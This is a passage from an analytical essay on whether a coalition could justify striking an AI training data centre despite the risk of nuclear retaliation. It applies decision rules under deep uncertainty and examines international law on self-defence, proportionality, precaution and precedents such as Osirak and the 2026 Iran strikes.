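Maximin cannot rank striking against not striking, because everyone might die either way. One could break the tie by counting extinction after a nuclear war as slightly worse than extinction without one, since people would suffer more before dying. That would rule out the strike, but it would be a strange reason, because the coalition would be ignoring a possible ten-percentage-point cut in the chance of extinction over a small difference between two outcomes in which everyone dies.

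A related rule, maxmin expected utility, does use probabilities. The coalition calculates each option's expected value using each committee member's probabilities, then picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. If only deaths count, that means choosing the option whose highest expected death toll is lowest. The calculation requires each member's estimate of the AI risk without a strike, which the ranges above leave out. The table gives these estimates for three imaginary advisers. It omits the background risk of nuclear war and any overlap between the two disasters.

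| Adviser | AI risk without a strike policy | AI risk with it | Added nuclear risk | Expected deaths without it | Expected deaths with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful | 20% | 10% | 0.1 points | 1.6 billion | 805 million |
| Moderate | 5% | 4% | 1 point | 400 million | 370 million |
| Fearful | 2% | 3% | 5 points | 160 million | 490 million |

The highest expected death toll is 1.6 billion without the strike policy and 805 million with it, so maxmin expected utility favours the policy. Suppose instead that the fearful adviser thinks AI is as dangerous as the hopeful one does, and that the policy would raise the risk from 20 to 21 per cent. This adviser still thinks the policy would add 330 million expected deaths, but the highest toll with the policy is now 1.93 billion, so the rule favours having no policy. The result can therefore depend on whether the people most afraid of AI agree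 that force would help. They may well disagree, because someone who thinks superintelligence would be lethal could also think that bombing one data centre would make the remaining developers hurry.

A coalition that tries to avoid this problem by counting only the difference the policy makes, with inaction scored as zero, treats inaction as safe, which is the point in dispute. Under this scoring, the strike's lowest score is −330 million, and inaction ranks above any policy that could do net harm.

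Mogensen and Thorstad object that rules of this kind give the most extreme estimates too much influence. In the table, the moderate adviser's numbers could all change a lot without affecting the result.

Minimax regret picks the option whose worst possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. In the lake case, treatment could turn out at most 5 points worse than doing nothing, while doing nothing could turn out 7 points worse than treatment, so the rule favours treatment. The strike policy could at worst add 330 million expected deaths, on the fearful adviser's numbers, while holding back could fail to avert 795 million. The rule therefore favours the strike in both versions of the table, because it uses only the differences between the options' outcomes.

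This is probably the best result supporters can get from rules that don't rely on a single set of probabilities, but it depends heavily on the hopeful adviser's estimate. If that adviser thought the policy would cut the AI risk by 4 points instead of 10, the regret for holding back would fall to 315 million, and the rule would favour restraint. An adviser who wanted a war could therefore make the rule favour the policy by exaggerating how much it would cut the risk.

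### Robust satisficing

Analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, developed another approach, which Mogensen and Thorstad examine at length. The analysts use a computer to simulate many possible futures, then look for a policy that does reasonably well in most of them, rather than the best policy on one forecast. The rule behind this approach is called robust satisficing, where "satisficing" means accepting what is good enough. In a study of climate policy, Robalino and Lempert compared carbon taxes, subsidies for clean technology, and a combination of the two across 1,611 sets of assumptions. The combined policy did well when climate damage and certain market failures were both moderately or very likely.

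The coalition would first have to decide what counts as satisfactory. Suppose it calls a choice satisfactory if it leads to at most 100 million more expected deaths than the alternative. If we spread points evenly over every combination of values in the two ranges above, the strike is satisfactory at 88 per cent of them and holding back at 35 per cent, so the strike looks robust. But if the strike could reduce AI risk by at most 2 percentage points, it would be satisfactory at only 55 per cent of the points, and holding back at 97 per cent.

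Spreading the points evenly also assumes that every combination deserves equal weight. Mogensen and Thorstad worry that measures of robustness may bring probabilities back in this way after the analyst has said that none are available, though they think the worry may be answerable. They also found no guidance on how large a shortfall can be and still count as small. 100 million expected deaths would seem modest to someone thinking about extinction but outrageous to anyone else.

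Ben-Haim avoids probabilities altogether in an article on choosing between options for deterrence. He asks how wrong the estimates could be before an option failed to meet a critical requirement. A coalition might expect a 2-point cut in AI risk and 1 point of added nuclear risk, and require only that the policy not cause more deaths than it averts. By the coalition's own estimates, the policy averts 160 million deaths and adds 50 million. If the AI benefit were 52 per cent smaller than expected and the nuclear danger 52 per cent larger, the two would be about equal. That margin is tiny for a forecast of nuclear retaliation, given that the top of the range above for the added nuclear risk is fifty times the bottom.

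Nobody yet knows whether these methods lead to better decisions on questions like this. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that the methods are recent and that the policies they are meant for will play out over very long periods. In practice, the RAND analysts would also use the results to design a third option that did better than the first two. That is sensible advice for a real government, but the assumption here that force is necessary rules out a third option.

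### Kavka's disaster avoidance principle

The American philosopher Gregory Kavka examined a closely related choice in 1980. The United States could keep its nuclear weapons, which carried a smaller risk of nuclear war, or give them up, which carried a larger risk of Soviet domination. Nobody could put reliable numbers on either risk. Under maximin, the United States should disarm because nuclear war is the worse outcome, however unlikely. Kavka thought neither maximin nor expected utility was plausible for a choice like this. He proposed the disaster avoidance principle, which is to choose the option with the lower chance of disaster, even if one knows only which chance is lower and not by how much. He concluded that deterrence was permissible on utilitarian grounds.

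For the strike policy, this means adding up the chances of AI extinction and nuclear war. If the policy lowers the AI risk by 1 percentage point and raises the nuclear risk by 1.2, the total chance of disaster rises slightly, so the policy fails Kavka's principle. It does better on expected value, because it averts 80 million expected deaths and adds 60 million. Kavka's principle is the stricter of the two because it ignores how much worse extinction is than nuclear war. That was reasonable for two disasters of roughly similar size. Anyone who agrees with Parfit that extinction is far worse than a war with survivors will think the principle leaves out the most important fact.

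McMahan (1986) used a rule that keeps this difference to argue against nuclear deterrence in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*. Under this rule, one policy is better than another if it makes a very bad outcome less likely, even if it makes a significantly less bad outcome more likely, as long as the increase is not significantly greater than the decrease and there are no other serious drawbacks. McMahan treated nuclear war as the very bad outcome and Soviet domination as the less bad one. If extinction by AI is instead the very bad outcome and nuclear war the less bad one, the rule may well permit a policy that lowers the risk of extinction by 1 point but raises the risk of nuclear war by 1.2. It can then justify risking the use of nuclear weapons, although it originally supported giving them up. The principle that supported keeping them now supports caution.

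Both rules require the coalition to know roughly how the two changes compare. Kavka could reasonably claim to know which of his two risks was more likely, since a disarmed America would have had little chance of resisting Soviet pressure. For the strike policy, people disagree about how the changes in AI risk and nuclear risk compare. The ranges above include a case in which the AI risk falls a hundred times as much as the nuclear risk rises, and a case in which both rise.

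Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, also examines a logical problem with a rule much like Kavka's, with the added clause that if two options are equally likely to end in catastrophe, neither is ruled out. If one plan has a 2 per cent chance of extinction and a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war, and another has those figures reversed, both have a 3 per cent chance of disaster, so both are acceptable under the rule. But if everything else is equal, it is surely better for the worse outcome to be the less likely one, so only the second plan is acceptable. Stewart proves that the rule conflicts with this principle even when many of the probabilities and values cannot be compared.

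A defender could drop the clause about ties, as Stewart recognises, and use other considerations to choose between equally dangerous plans. But that helps only when the chances of disaster are exactly equal. Applied without limits, Kavka's principle would still prefer a plan that is certain to kill a million people if it made disaster one in a trillion less likely. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, finds it similarly difficult to reconcile two plausible versions of precaution with accepting any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods.

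Kavka also wrote about threats, which provide most of the strike policy's benefit if they work. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, he argues that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. His example is a country that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, although retaliation would kill millions of civilians and might destroy the human race. A coalition could similarly argue that its threat is proportionate even if a strike would not be, since it will probably never have to strike.

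The argument works only if the threat is very likely to succeed, a bluff is likely to fail, and the balance of harms substantially favours making the threat. A coalition that cannot tell whether 70 per cent of threatened states would give in or only 1 per cent cannot claim to meet these conditions. Kavka adds that a rational and morally good agent could not intend to do something it believed wrong, because nobody can rationally intend to do what they recognise they would have conclusive reasons not to do. A coalition that had concluded a strike would be wrong could therefore sincerely threaten one only by becoming less rational or less moral.

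### The precautionary principle

Under the precautionary principle, people should guard against serious harm without waiting for proof that it will happen. Both supporters and opponents of the strike policy can easily invoke it. Supporters can argue that extinction is irreversible, the science is unsettled, and proof would come too late. Opponents can argue that a strike on a nuclear power could also cause irreversible harm, and nobody can prove that it wouldn't.

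The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to make the principle precise by specifying when maximin is reasonable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he requires that the decision-makers have no reliable knowledge of the probabilities, that they care relatively little about gains above the minimum maximin guarantees, that the options it rejects have unacceptable outcomes, and that the dangers be realistic. His everyday example is buying insurance, where you accept the certain loss of a small premium to avoid a loss you could not bear.

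An inspected, worldwide halt to AI training would resemble insurance if every state complied. People would lose some useful technology and avoid a possible catastrophe. The strike policy doesn't resemble insurance because it guarantees no acceptable minimum. Its worst outcome is as unacceptable as the worst outcome of doing nothing. Gardiner's principle therefore counts against the training run but doesn't support bombing it, even if a coalition has run out of other options.

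The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong forms of the precautionary principle are paralysing, because every option carries risks and the principle therefore forbids them all. He kept a narrower rule for potential catastrophes to which nobody can assign probabilities. Under this rule, governments should try to eliminate the worst of the worst cases, but they must also consider what they would lose by taking the precaution. The narrower rule gives the coalition more support, because extinction is worse than nuclear war and the strike policy is meant to prevent it. However, the policy would only make extinction less likely, and it carries a risk of nuclear war, which itself calls for precaution. A government could use Sunstein's rule to defend either choice, depending on how much it thought a strike would reduce the risk of extinction.

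Hopster observes that scholars who disagree about nearly everything else in this debate accept that precaution requires a realistic threat. Nuclear war and AI extinction both seem to meet that standard, so neither side can easily dismiss the other's danger as a fantasy. Thousands of nuclear weapons exist, and many AI researchers put the chance of extinction or a comparable outcome from AI at 5 or 10 per cent. These estimates could be badly wrong, but it would be odd to call a danger far-fetched when so many specialists take it seriously.

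Waiting for better evidence, the other obvious response, can also be dangerous. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, lists a project on speculative catastrophes, including those from machine intelligence, that starts from the problem that researching a danger can itself create catastrophic risk. Experiments that make viruses more infectious are a standard example. For AI, the most informative test of whether a very powerful system is dangerous might be to build one.

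### Preferring a known risk to an unknown one

Many people dislike unknown odds as well as bad ones. Daniel Ellsberg showed this with a choice between two urns. In the version in Technion's *Robust-Satisficing Behavior* (2020), one urn holds 49 per cent white balls and 51 per cent black, and the other holds an unknown mixture of the two. Most people draw from the first urn whether the prize is for a black ball or a white one. No single estimate of the unknown mixture explains both choices, because someone who thinks the second urn has fewer than 51 per cent black balls must think it has more than 49 per cent white ones, and should switch to it when white wins.

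Scientists understand the damage nuclear weapons do, but that knowledge doesn't establish the chance that a raid would start a war. A supporter of the strike therefore can't use it to argue that nuclear war is the risk with known probabilities. The coalition would also face the nuclear danger on top of whatever danger from AI remained after the strike.

Supporters of the strike policy can make a better argument from the table. Expected deaths range from 160 million to 1.6 billion without the policy, but only from 370 million to 805 million with it. Someone who disliked unknown odds might accept some extra expected deaths to get that narrower range. But in the version where the fearful adviser thinks AI is very dangerous and force will backfire, the same dislike counts against the strike, because the range is wider with the policy (370 million to 1.93 billion) than without it (400 million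 to 1.6 billion).

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes this attitude from what it calls risk-avoidance, giving extra weight to worse outcomes even when their probabilities are known, and argues that risk-avoidance is the better basis for precaution. That seems right for the strike, because the reason to fear extinction is how bad it would be, and learning its exact probability would not make it less bad. If the coalition counted each death in an extinction twice, one point of AI risk would offset 3.2 points of nuclear risk instead of 1.6. But a war that killed 5 billion people would also be among the worst outcomes, and giving it the same extra weight would return the ratio to 1.6.

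### Cluelessness

A more radical doubt is that nobody has any idea whether the strike policy would do more good than harm in the long run. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes an easy form of this problem from a hard one. In the easy form, you help someone across the road, which slightly changes the timing of everything they do next and perhaps which children strangers will have. One of those children might become a tyrant, but you have no reason to think this more likely than a tyrant being born because you walked past. Greaves therefore thinks you can ignore both possibilities.

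In the hard form, there are serious reasons on each side and no clear way to weigh them. The strike policy raises many problems of this kind. A raid might frighten governments into a lasting ban on dangerous AI, or convince them that they need powerful AI for their own defence. A limited nuclear war might make the survivors more careful with technology, or leave them with military governments that trusted nobody. Unlike the two imaginary tyrants, these possibilities don't cancel out, because each rests on something we know about how governments behave.

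One way to recognise the hard form is to make one option slightly better and see whether that settles the choice. Suppose someone cannot decide whether the coalition should strike, and then learns that one of the twenty people in the building has gone home. If the two options had been equally good, one fewer death should decide the matter in favour of striking. For most people it wouldn't, which suggests that they had never judged the options to be equal.

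Greaves's cluelessness problem is most damaging to arguments for the strike that rely on future generations. These arguments require the effects of force to be favourable over millions of years, and a change of a tenth of a percentage point in either direction could reverse the result. The problem matters less when comparing deaths over the next decade, because we know fairly well what a hundred nuclear explosions would do to the people under them. Cluelessness is also no reason to prefer inaction, since the distant effects of letting the training run continue are just as hard to foresee.

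### Harms that may have no common measure

In *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987), John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez argued that better forecasts would not solve the problem. They belong to the natural law tradition, which holds that there are several basic human goods, such as life, knowledge and friendship, none of which is a quantity of some more general good. In their view, nobody can rationally add up the evils of nuclear war and those of Soviet domination and find that one total is larger. For the same reason, they rejected utilitarian arguments both for keeping the weapons and for giving them up. Their own case for disarmament was that deterrence involves an intention to kill innocent people, which they considered always wrong.

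The objection looks weaker when both disasters consist mainly of deaths. A war that kills 5 billion people and an extinction that kills 8 billion seem measurable on the same scale, unlike a war and a foreign occupation. If everyone killed in the war would also have died in the extinction, we don't need a theory of value to see that the extinction is worse. But the strike policy requires comparing risks to different people, some of whom would die only because the coalition acted. Extinction would also end every language, religion and family, and Finnis and his colleagues could fairly ask how to weigh that loss against deaths.

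Natural law theorists' positive view doesn't settle the case either. The coalition would attack a building with conventional weapons and hope that nobody launched a nuclear missile in reply, so it need not intend to kill the innocent. These theorists generally judge unintended harm partly by fairness, for instance by asking whether those who impose a risk would accept it in the victims' place. That is a sensible question to ask a government whose own cities lie beyond the range of the host's missiles, but it leaves a great deal to judgement when the coalition's own people would share the danger.

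Sinnott-Armstrong (1990), in *The Ethics of the Bomb*, argues that some moral problems have no solution, because each option is somewhat wrong and neither is objectively more wrong than the other. If nuclear deterrence is such a problem, he says, reasonable people can disagree about it. The same may be true of some versions of the strike policy, but not all. A strike that made both disasters more likely would be disproportionate on any view, and one that greatly reduced the risk of extinction while barely affecting the risk of war would be easy to defend. The range used throughout this section includes both cases.

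### The bishops' burden of proof

In their 1983 pastoral letter, *The Challenge of Peace*, the Catholic bishops of the United States proposed a way to decide without settling the probabilities. They put the burden of proof on those who claimed, as some strategists did, that a nuclear war could stay limited. The bishops were highly sceptical. They asked whether leaders would know enough about what was happening, whether leaders could make very precise decisions under such pressure, and whether anyone could rule out computer errors. Sinnott-Armstrong lists the bishops among the critics who focus on the intentions behind deterrence, but this part of their letter concerns escalation.

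The bishops were considering the use of nuclear weapons, and the coalition would not be the first to use them. Their reasoning still applies, because the coalition would be relying on a nuclear-armed government to show restraint after an attack on its territory. If the coalition cannot show that retaliation is unlikely or would stay limited, the bishops' rule counts against the strike. Pointing to earlier raids on nuclear powers that drew no nuclear response would not be enough, since five such cases are compatible with a 10 per cent chance of nuclear retaliation each time.

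Supporters of the strike policy can reply that inaction also needs justification. *The Precautionary Principle* (2014) argues that when an action might severely harm the public everywhere, those who propose it must establish with near-certainty that it is safe. AI developers propose to train systems that many experts consider dangerous, and they have not met that standard. A government that lets the work continue is also making a choice, and if everyone died, having done nothing would hardly excuse it. Goodin (1995), in *Nuclear disarmament as a moral certainty*, makes the related complaint that nuclear strategists have given up on certainty even where people could reasonably seek it.

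The reply is convincing against the developers, who could simply stop, but less convincing as a defence of the strike. If the developers cannot show that the system is safe, and the coalition cannot show that the host will not launch its missiles in response to a strike, the natural conclusion is that the developers should not train the system and the coalition should not bomb it. Developers who carry on anyway are in the wrong, but their failure to show that the system is safe is not evidence that the host will hold back.

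The coalition should at least have to apply the same standard of evidence to both dangers, and so should its opponents. Someone who wants near-certainty that a strike will not escalate has no good reason to accept less from a company that says its AI system will not kill anyone.

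## Why the law has no method for comparing probabilistic harms

International law has no single standard of evidence for both dangers, so a coalition that wanted to apply one would have to invent it. Suppose a court had to judge the policy in the earlier example, which cuts AI risk by 2 percentage points and raises nuclear risk by 1 point, averting 160 million expected deaths and adding 50 million. To reach a verdict from these figures, the court would need rules on which harms count, how likely a harm must be, how good the evidence must be, how much risk is tolerable, and who decides.

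### What the law of self-defence supplies

The strike kills the twenty people in the building, but the expected toll is 50 million if the court includes deaths from the host's retaliation. The International Law Association recommends weighing the harm done by defensive force against the aims it achieves, but Dill (2023), in *Threats to state survival as emergencies in international law*, points out that the association's report does not specify whose interests or which harms to count. Kreß thinks disagreement over what to count is one likely reason governments hesitate to commit to a quantitative test, and adds that the necessary predictions are often hard to make.

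A threshold of probability could decide the case by itself. If the court ignored every danger below 1.5 per cent, it would count the extinction risk but not the nuclear-war risk. If it ignored every danger below 5 per cent, it would count neither, and the coalition would have killed twenty people for no benefit the court could recognise. The law sets a threshold for the attack that a state wants to prevent, but none for the harm that the state's own defensive force might do. Weller (2026), in *With Iran attacks, President Trump is making the use of force*, explains that a state may act in anticipation only when the other side has readied its forces for an immediate attack and decided to launch it.

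Courts have said more about proof, but mainly about proof of past events. In the Oil Platforms case (2003), the International Court of Justice considered whether Iran had laid the mine that damaged an American warship in 1988. Other mines found in the area had serial numbers matching those on Iranian mines. The judges called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and found that the United States had not proved Iran's responsibility. No comparable evidence could show that the chance of Chinese retaliation is 1 per cent rather than 10.

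The court would also need a rule on how cautious to be. If it gave four times the weight to each death that the coalition helped to cause, the 50 million would count as 200 million and the policy would fail. Kreß holds that the victim of an attack need not accept more than a negligible risk that the attack will continue. This allows a defender to be very cautious about its own safety, but it doesn't settle how cautious the defender must be about the safety of the people its force endangers.

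The government that orders a strike decides at the time whether it is proportionate. The International Court of Justice can rule on a use of force only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction, and its Oil Platforms judgment came fifteen years after the mine exploded.

### Paragraph 43 of the nuclear weapons opinion

In December 1994, the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Some states argued that a nuclear response could never be proportionate, because a nuclear exchange would very probably escalate and the risk of devastation was extremely high. The Court did not adopt this argument, which would have given the law at least one firm rule about catastrophic risk.

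In paragraph 43 of *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the International Court of Justice said it did not need to quantify the risks of nuclear weapons or decide whether any tactical nuclear weapons were precise enough to limit those risks. The court considered it enough to note that the nature of nuclear weapons and "the profound risks associated therewith" were further considerations "to be borne in mind" by states that believed they could make a proportionate nuclear response.

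Burroughs (2024), in *The Inadmissibility of Nuclear Threats*, takes this to mean that a proportionality judgement must include the risk of escalation. This is a fair reading, supported by the French text, in which states "must" keep the risks in mind. But a government could comply by briefly considering the risks before launching its missiles. Paragraph 43 does not specify what probability of escalation would be too high, or how to tell whether a larger benefit would excuse a larger risk.

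The refusal to quantify is also weaker evidence than it looks. The Court was answering an abstract question that specified no war, target or warhead, so it had very little to quantify. Judges ruling on a real strike might attempt an estimate, though they would have no precedent to follow.

Paragraph 43 concerns a defender that uses nuclear weapons itself. The coalition would fire conventional missiles, and the host would consider a nuclear response. A lawyer could still extend the reasoning to the coalition, because the Court treated the risk of escalation as relevant to the defender's own proportionality, even though that risk depends partly on what the enemy does next. This gives some support to including deaths from the host's retaliation when assessing the coalition's proportionality. But the Court tied the risks to the nature of nuclear weapons, and a coalition that fired none could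 argue that the risks were the host's responsibility.

The Court also thought it imperative to consider the damage nuclear weapons can do to "generations to come". It had in mind genetic defects, illness and a damaged environment, which harm people who will exist. These harms add to the nuclear side of the comparison, but they don't help the coalition count the people whom extinction would prevent from being born.

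The coalition might get more help from the part of the opinion where the Court could not decide whether nuclear weapons would be lawful in an extreme circumstance of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. The Court adopted that conclusion only by its president's casting vote. If a threat to survival might justify even nuclear weapons, a coalition facing extinction might expect some latitude to use a conventional missile. However, the host's government might think its own survival was at stake and claim the same latitude for a nuclear reply.

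### When the benefit comes from the threat

The strike policy is meant to work mainly by deterrence, and under the same opinion a threat of force is lawful only if the force itself would be. In the earlier four-step example, the policy easily passes the simple comparison, but the threatened strike fails it. The policy averted 656 million expected deaths and added 120 million, but most of that benefit came from the 70 per cent chance that the threatened state would give in. Once a state has defied the threat, that benefit is gone. The strike would then halve a 10 per cent risk of extinction, averting 400 million expected deaths, and carry a 10 per cent chance of a full nuclear exchange, adding 500 million.

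A court that required the benefit to outweigh the harm would also have to call the threat unlawful, even though the threat saves most of the lives. Soft proportionality might tolerate the strike, since 500 million does not obviously "substantially" outweigh 400 million. Kavka argued that it is sometimes right to threaten what it would be wrong to do, but the Court's rule does not allow this.

Cormier and Hood (2026) argue in *‘All Options Are on the Table’* that a threat breaches the UN Charter only if it is credible and aimed at a specific target. In their view, most nuclear deterrence policies escape the ban because governments address them to the world at large. On this reading, a coalition could perhaps lawfully announce that it would bomb any prohibited data centre anywhere, but not send the same warning specifically to Moscow. That would be a problem for Yudkowsky, who wanted the allies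 to make their intentions unmistakable to Russia.

### The threatened state as its own judge

Dill argues that international law in practice leaves the state under attack to judge proportionality. She compares this with domestic law, under which someone who kills in self-defence may have to answer to a court, and may not kill fifty bystanders even if that is the only way to survive. When an armed threat endangers the whole community, however, domestic law tends to let the government decide what is necessary. International courts treat a state under attack partly like the individual, since they review whether an armed attack took place, but on proportionality they treat it more like the government in an emergency.

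Her evidence comes from legal writing and from what court rulings leave unspecified. Some authorities presume that resorting to force is proportionate once an armed attack has occurred. Even scholars who want a continuing assessment do not argue that a state must sue for peace when its total force becomes excessive. The International Court of Justice affirms the proportionality requirement in general terms but rarely identifies the measures that would exceed it. A 2005 ruling is a partial exception. The court found that Uganda's seizure of airports and towns hundreds of kilometres inside the Congo did not seem proportionate to the cross-border raids Uganda complained of. The judges were comparing a completed operation with past attacks, so they had no future risks to estimate.

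Dill's explanation is that no international police force exists to rescue a state that a court has ordered to stop fighting, so lawyers and judges avoid making demands that a threatened government would be sure to ignore. This is convincing, but much of the evidence is that courts did not ask certain questions, and governments do sometimes call another state's war disproportionate, as several did over Gaza. The record is clearer evidence of a lack of enforcement than of a right for each state to judge its own case.

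Dill thinks the deference is a mistake when a war could spread. International law depends on the survival of the international community, so she would treat force that foreseeably threatens that community as disproportionate even when a state's survival is at stake. This rule would be useful in an ordinary war, but it doesn't settle the case of the strike. The coalition also claims to be acting for the survival of the international community, and her rule covers only a conflict between that community's survival and a single state's. She accepts that people would still dispute which means of defence risk enough escalation to be disproportionate.

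Deference is especially hard to defend when the benefit is itself an estimate. An invaded state may overstate how much force it needs, but the invasion itself is hard to fabricate. A coalition that estimated both the danger from AI and the danger of retaliation could pass almost any test by adjusting either estimate.

### Expected harm in the law of armed conflict

Military lawyers routinely judge predicted harm. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) prohibits an individual attack if the civilian losses "expected" would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage "anticipated". In the Galić case of 2003, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected. That standard of proof is workable, and a court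 could apply it to the strike.

The Protocol's proportionality rule would not be enough to decide the case. Its word "expected" does not refer to a mathematical expected value, and the Protocol gives no probability below which a possible harm stops counting. The coalition also could not draw on experience of many similar cases, as an officer can when he expects a bomb to kill five people in the house next door. Preventing a possible extinction some years from now is hardly a concrete and direct military advantage. Dill also notes that the rule is not sensitive to harm to the international community or to the value of a state's war aims, which are the two things the coalition would have to compare.

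### Dams, emergencies and precaution

The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm, which cover activities such as running dams and factories, contain a better definition of risk. It includes both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. This covers a dam that will probably flood a neighbouring country's fields and a dam with a small chance of bursting and flooding a city. The commission's commentary refers to the combined effect of an accident's probability and the size of its impact, which is close to expected value.

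By this definition, both the training run and the strike would be risky. But the articles cover only activities that international law doesn't prohibit, and it prohibits bombing another country unless an exception applies. They mainly require states to assess hazards, notify their neighbours and negotiate a fair balance of interests. The commission listed factors for that balance, such as the degree of risk and the importance of the activity, but didn't weight them. A host that let a company train a dangerous system might well owe its neighbours an assessment, but the neighbours could not use the articles to work out how many deaths they may risk to stop the training.

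The plea of necessity requires weighing one state's danger against harm to another. Hungary relied on it to justify abandoning its part of a joint dam project on the Danube in 1989, arguing partly that the works threatened Budapest's drinking water. In the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros judgment of 1997, the International Court of Justice accepted that a state's environment could be an essential interest, but it rejected the plea. Hungary had to establish the peril with the evidence available at the time, and fear of a possible peril was not enough. The judges added that a distant peril could still count as imminent if it was "certain and inevitable".

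Dill cites the case to show that the danger need not be close in time, which helps an argument about an AI system that might take years to become lethal. The required certainty is much harder to show. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's estimate of over 95 per cent could at least try, but a government relying on a 10 per cent chance could not. The plea cannot excuse force that the Charter forbids, so the judgment is at most a guide to how sure a court might want the coalition to be.

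Precaution requires far less certainty. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) reviews the main decisions. In a 2011 opinion on seabed mining, judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that a state's duty of due diligence applies where there are "plausible indications of potential risks", even if the scientific evidence is insufficient. The tribunal took the same approach to greenhouse gases in 2024. In its July 2025 opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice confirmed that customary law obliges states to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate. Under these opinions, the level of care depends on both the probability and the severity of the harm.

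Advanced AI and an attack on a nuclear power would both meet that threshold, so the coalition would face the paralysis that Sunstein described. Environmental law can use such a low threshold because its precautions are usually measures such as permits, filters and slower mining, which may be expensive but don't put millions of people at risk.

Under these rules, a state needs more certainty the more its response would harm others. It must regulate its own industry on plausible indications of danger. It may break a treaty only if it has established the peril, and it may use force only against an attack that is under way or, on the broader view, imminent. No court has stated this as a general principle. If one did, a strike that risked nuclear war would presumably need very strong evidence of the danger from AI, close to the near-certainty Dipert demanded.

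### Whether states must regulate AI

Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI because it might cause extinction. They class AI among activities where scientists disagree about whether a threat exists at all. In their view, the precautionary principle is now a general principle of international law that covers public health and hazardous technology as well as the environment. The right to life also obliges states to act against threats to life, even uncertain ones. Human rights courts already hear complaints about that right, so campaigners could bring a case about AI, as others have about climate change.

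Extending the precautionary principle beyond environmental law is open to challenge. In 1998, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body observed that the principle still lacked "authoritative formulation" outside that field, and some scholars think it applies only there. Druzin and colleagues also want AI developers to have to prove that their systems are safe, but they concede that this interpretation lacks sufficient international support. In the Pulp Mills case of 2010, the International Court of Justice found that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof under the treaty before it.

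If states have a duty to require safeguards on potentially lethal AI systems, a government that lets a company train one without them is breaking the law. Other states could protest, sue where a court has jurisdiction, or impose economic countermeasures. They could not lawfully respond with bombs, because failing to regulate is not an armed attack and countermeasures may not involve force. The breach might still affect how much harm a strike may lawfully do, since Kreß expects a host state to tolerate more harm the more responsible it is for the danger.

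The right to life also binds coalition members. If governments must protect people from an uncertain danger posed by AI, it is hard to see why they may expose the same people to an uncertain danger of nuclear war. Citizens of a coalition state could make that argument in the same courts.

### Osirak and Iran

Governments have had to judge attacks meant to prevent distant dangers before. On 19 June 1981, twelve days after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, the UN Security Council (1981) condemned the raid in resolution 487 as a "clear violation" of the Charter. All fifteen members, including the United States, voted in favour.

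In the preamble, the Council warned that the attack could "at any time explode the situation in the area", with grave consequences for all states, but it did not compare this risk of escalation with the chance that Iraq would build and use a bomb. Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador, explained that her government objected because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means, which is a point about necessity. Yudkowsky cited the raid as a precedent for his policy. It is a precedent for attempting such a strike, but legally it counts against his policy, even though the Council imposed no sanctions on Israel.

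The legal arguments over Iran also did not rely on probabilities. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law*, which defends the American position, the United States told the Security Council in a letter of 27 June that it had acted in collective self-defence of Israel, which was already in an armed conflict with Iran. An argument based on an attack already under way does not require an estimate of how likely the attack is.

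Israel called the attack of 28 February 2026 pre-emptive. The Jerusalem Institute of Justice, which campaigns for Israel's legitimacy, defends it in *The Legality of the Joint Kinetic Operation* (2026) under a doctrine of the "Last Window of Opportunity". It argues that Iran could have produced the material for a bomb almost at once, and that a state need not wait for a nuclear first strike. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic told Middle East Eye that Iran had no nuclear weapon, that nothing proved its leaders would use one against the two states, and that no attack was imminent even on the broadest understanding of the word.

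The last-window doctrine is about when to act, and it assumes that a danger is coming. It would suit the strike policy well, because the end of a training run could be the last chance to stop a superintelligence, and a coalition that waited for an attack would wait too long. But a coalition might know the exact day a training run will finish and still have no idea whether the finished system would kill anyone.

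DW's *Did the US‑Israel strikes on Iran break international law?* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, condemned the offensive. Most international lawyers considered it illegal, but Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* describes many governments' reactions as mild or even supportive. The article attributes this partly to sympathy for the United States, hostility to Iran and Iran's own unlawful response, but says it may also reflect a deeper crisis in the rule of law. The Times of Israel reported the view that the strikes had a weak legal basis but were morally justified.

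The mild reactions to the war against Iran don't show that governments would accept a coalition bombing a data centre in China or Russia, because Iran had few powerful friends and no nuclear weapons. They also don't show that those governments had weighed the harms and found the war proportionate, since many may simply have been glad to see Iran weakened.

### Imminence and authorisation as substitutes for calculation

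The law has good reasons not to let each state act on its own calculation. Weller explains that the ban on pre-emptive war applies even when both sides expect to fight and the first to strike would gain an advantage. Without it, each would have an incentive to attack before the other did. A rule that let states attack based on their own forecasts would similarly favor the state with the most alarming forecast. The imminence requirement replaces forecasts with facts that outsiders can often check, such as whether an army has moved to the border.

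An AI project offers few facts of this kind. Nobody orders an attack, and the chips that train a lethal system look the same as those that train a useful one. If the pessimists are right, the system might show no hostility until nobody could stop it. The imminence requirement would then forbid a strike for as long as a strike could work. That is a serious defect if the danger is real, but if it isn't, the requirement prevents a pointless attack on a nuclear power without anyone having to agree on a probability.

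Collective authorisation is more promising because it doesn't depend on an armed attack. The Security Council can authorise force against a threat to the peace, so it could lawfully order the destruction of a data centre. Nine of its fifteen members would have to vote in favour, with no permanent member voting against. Persuading governments with such different interests would test the evidence, much like the test Dipert recommends.

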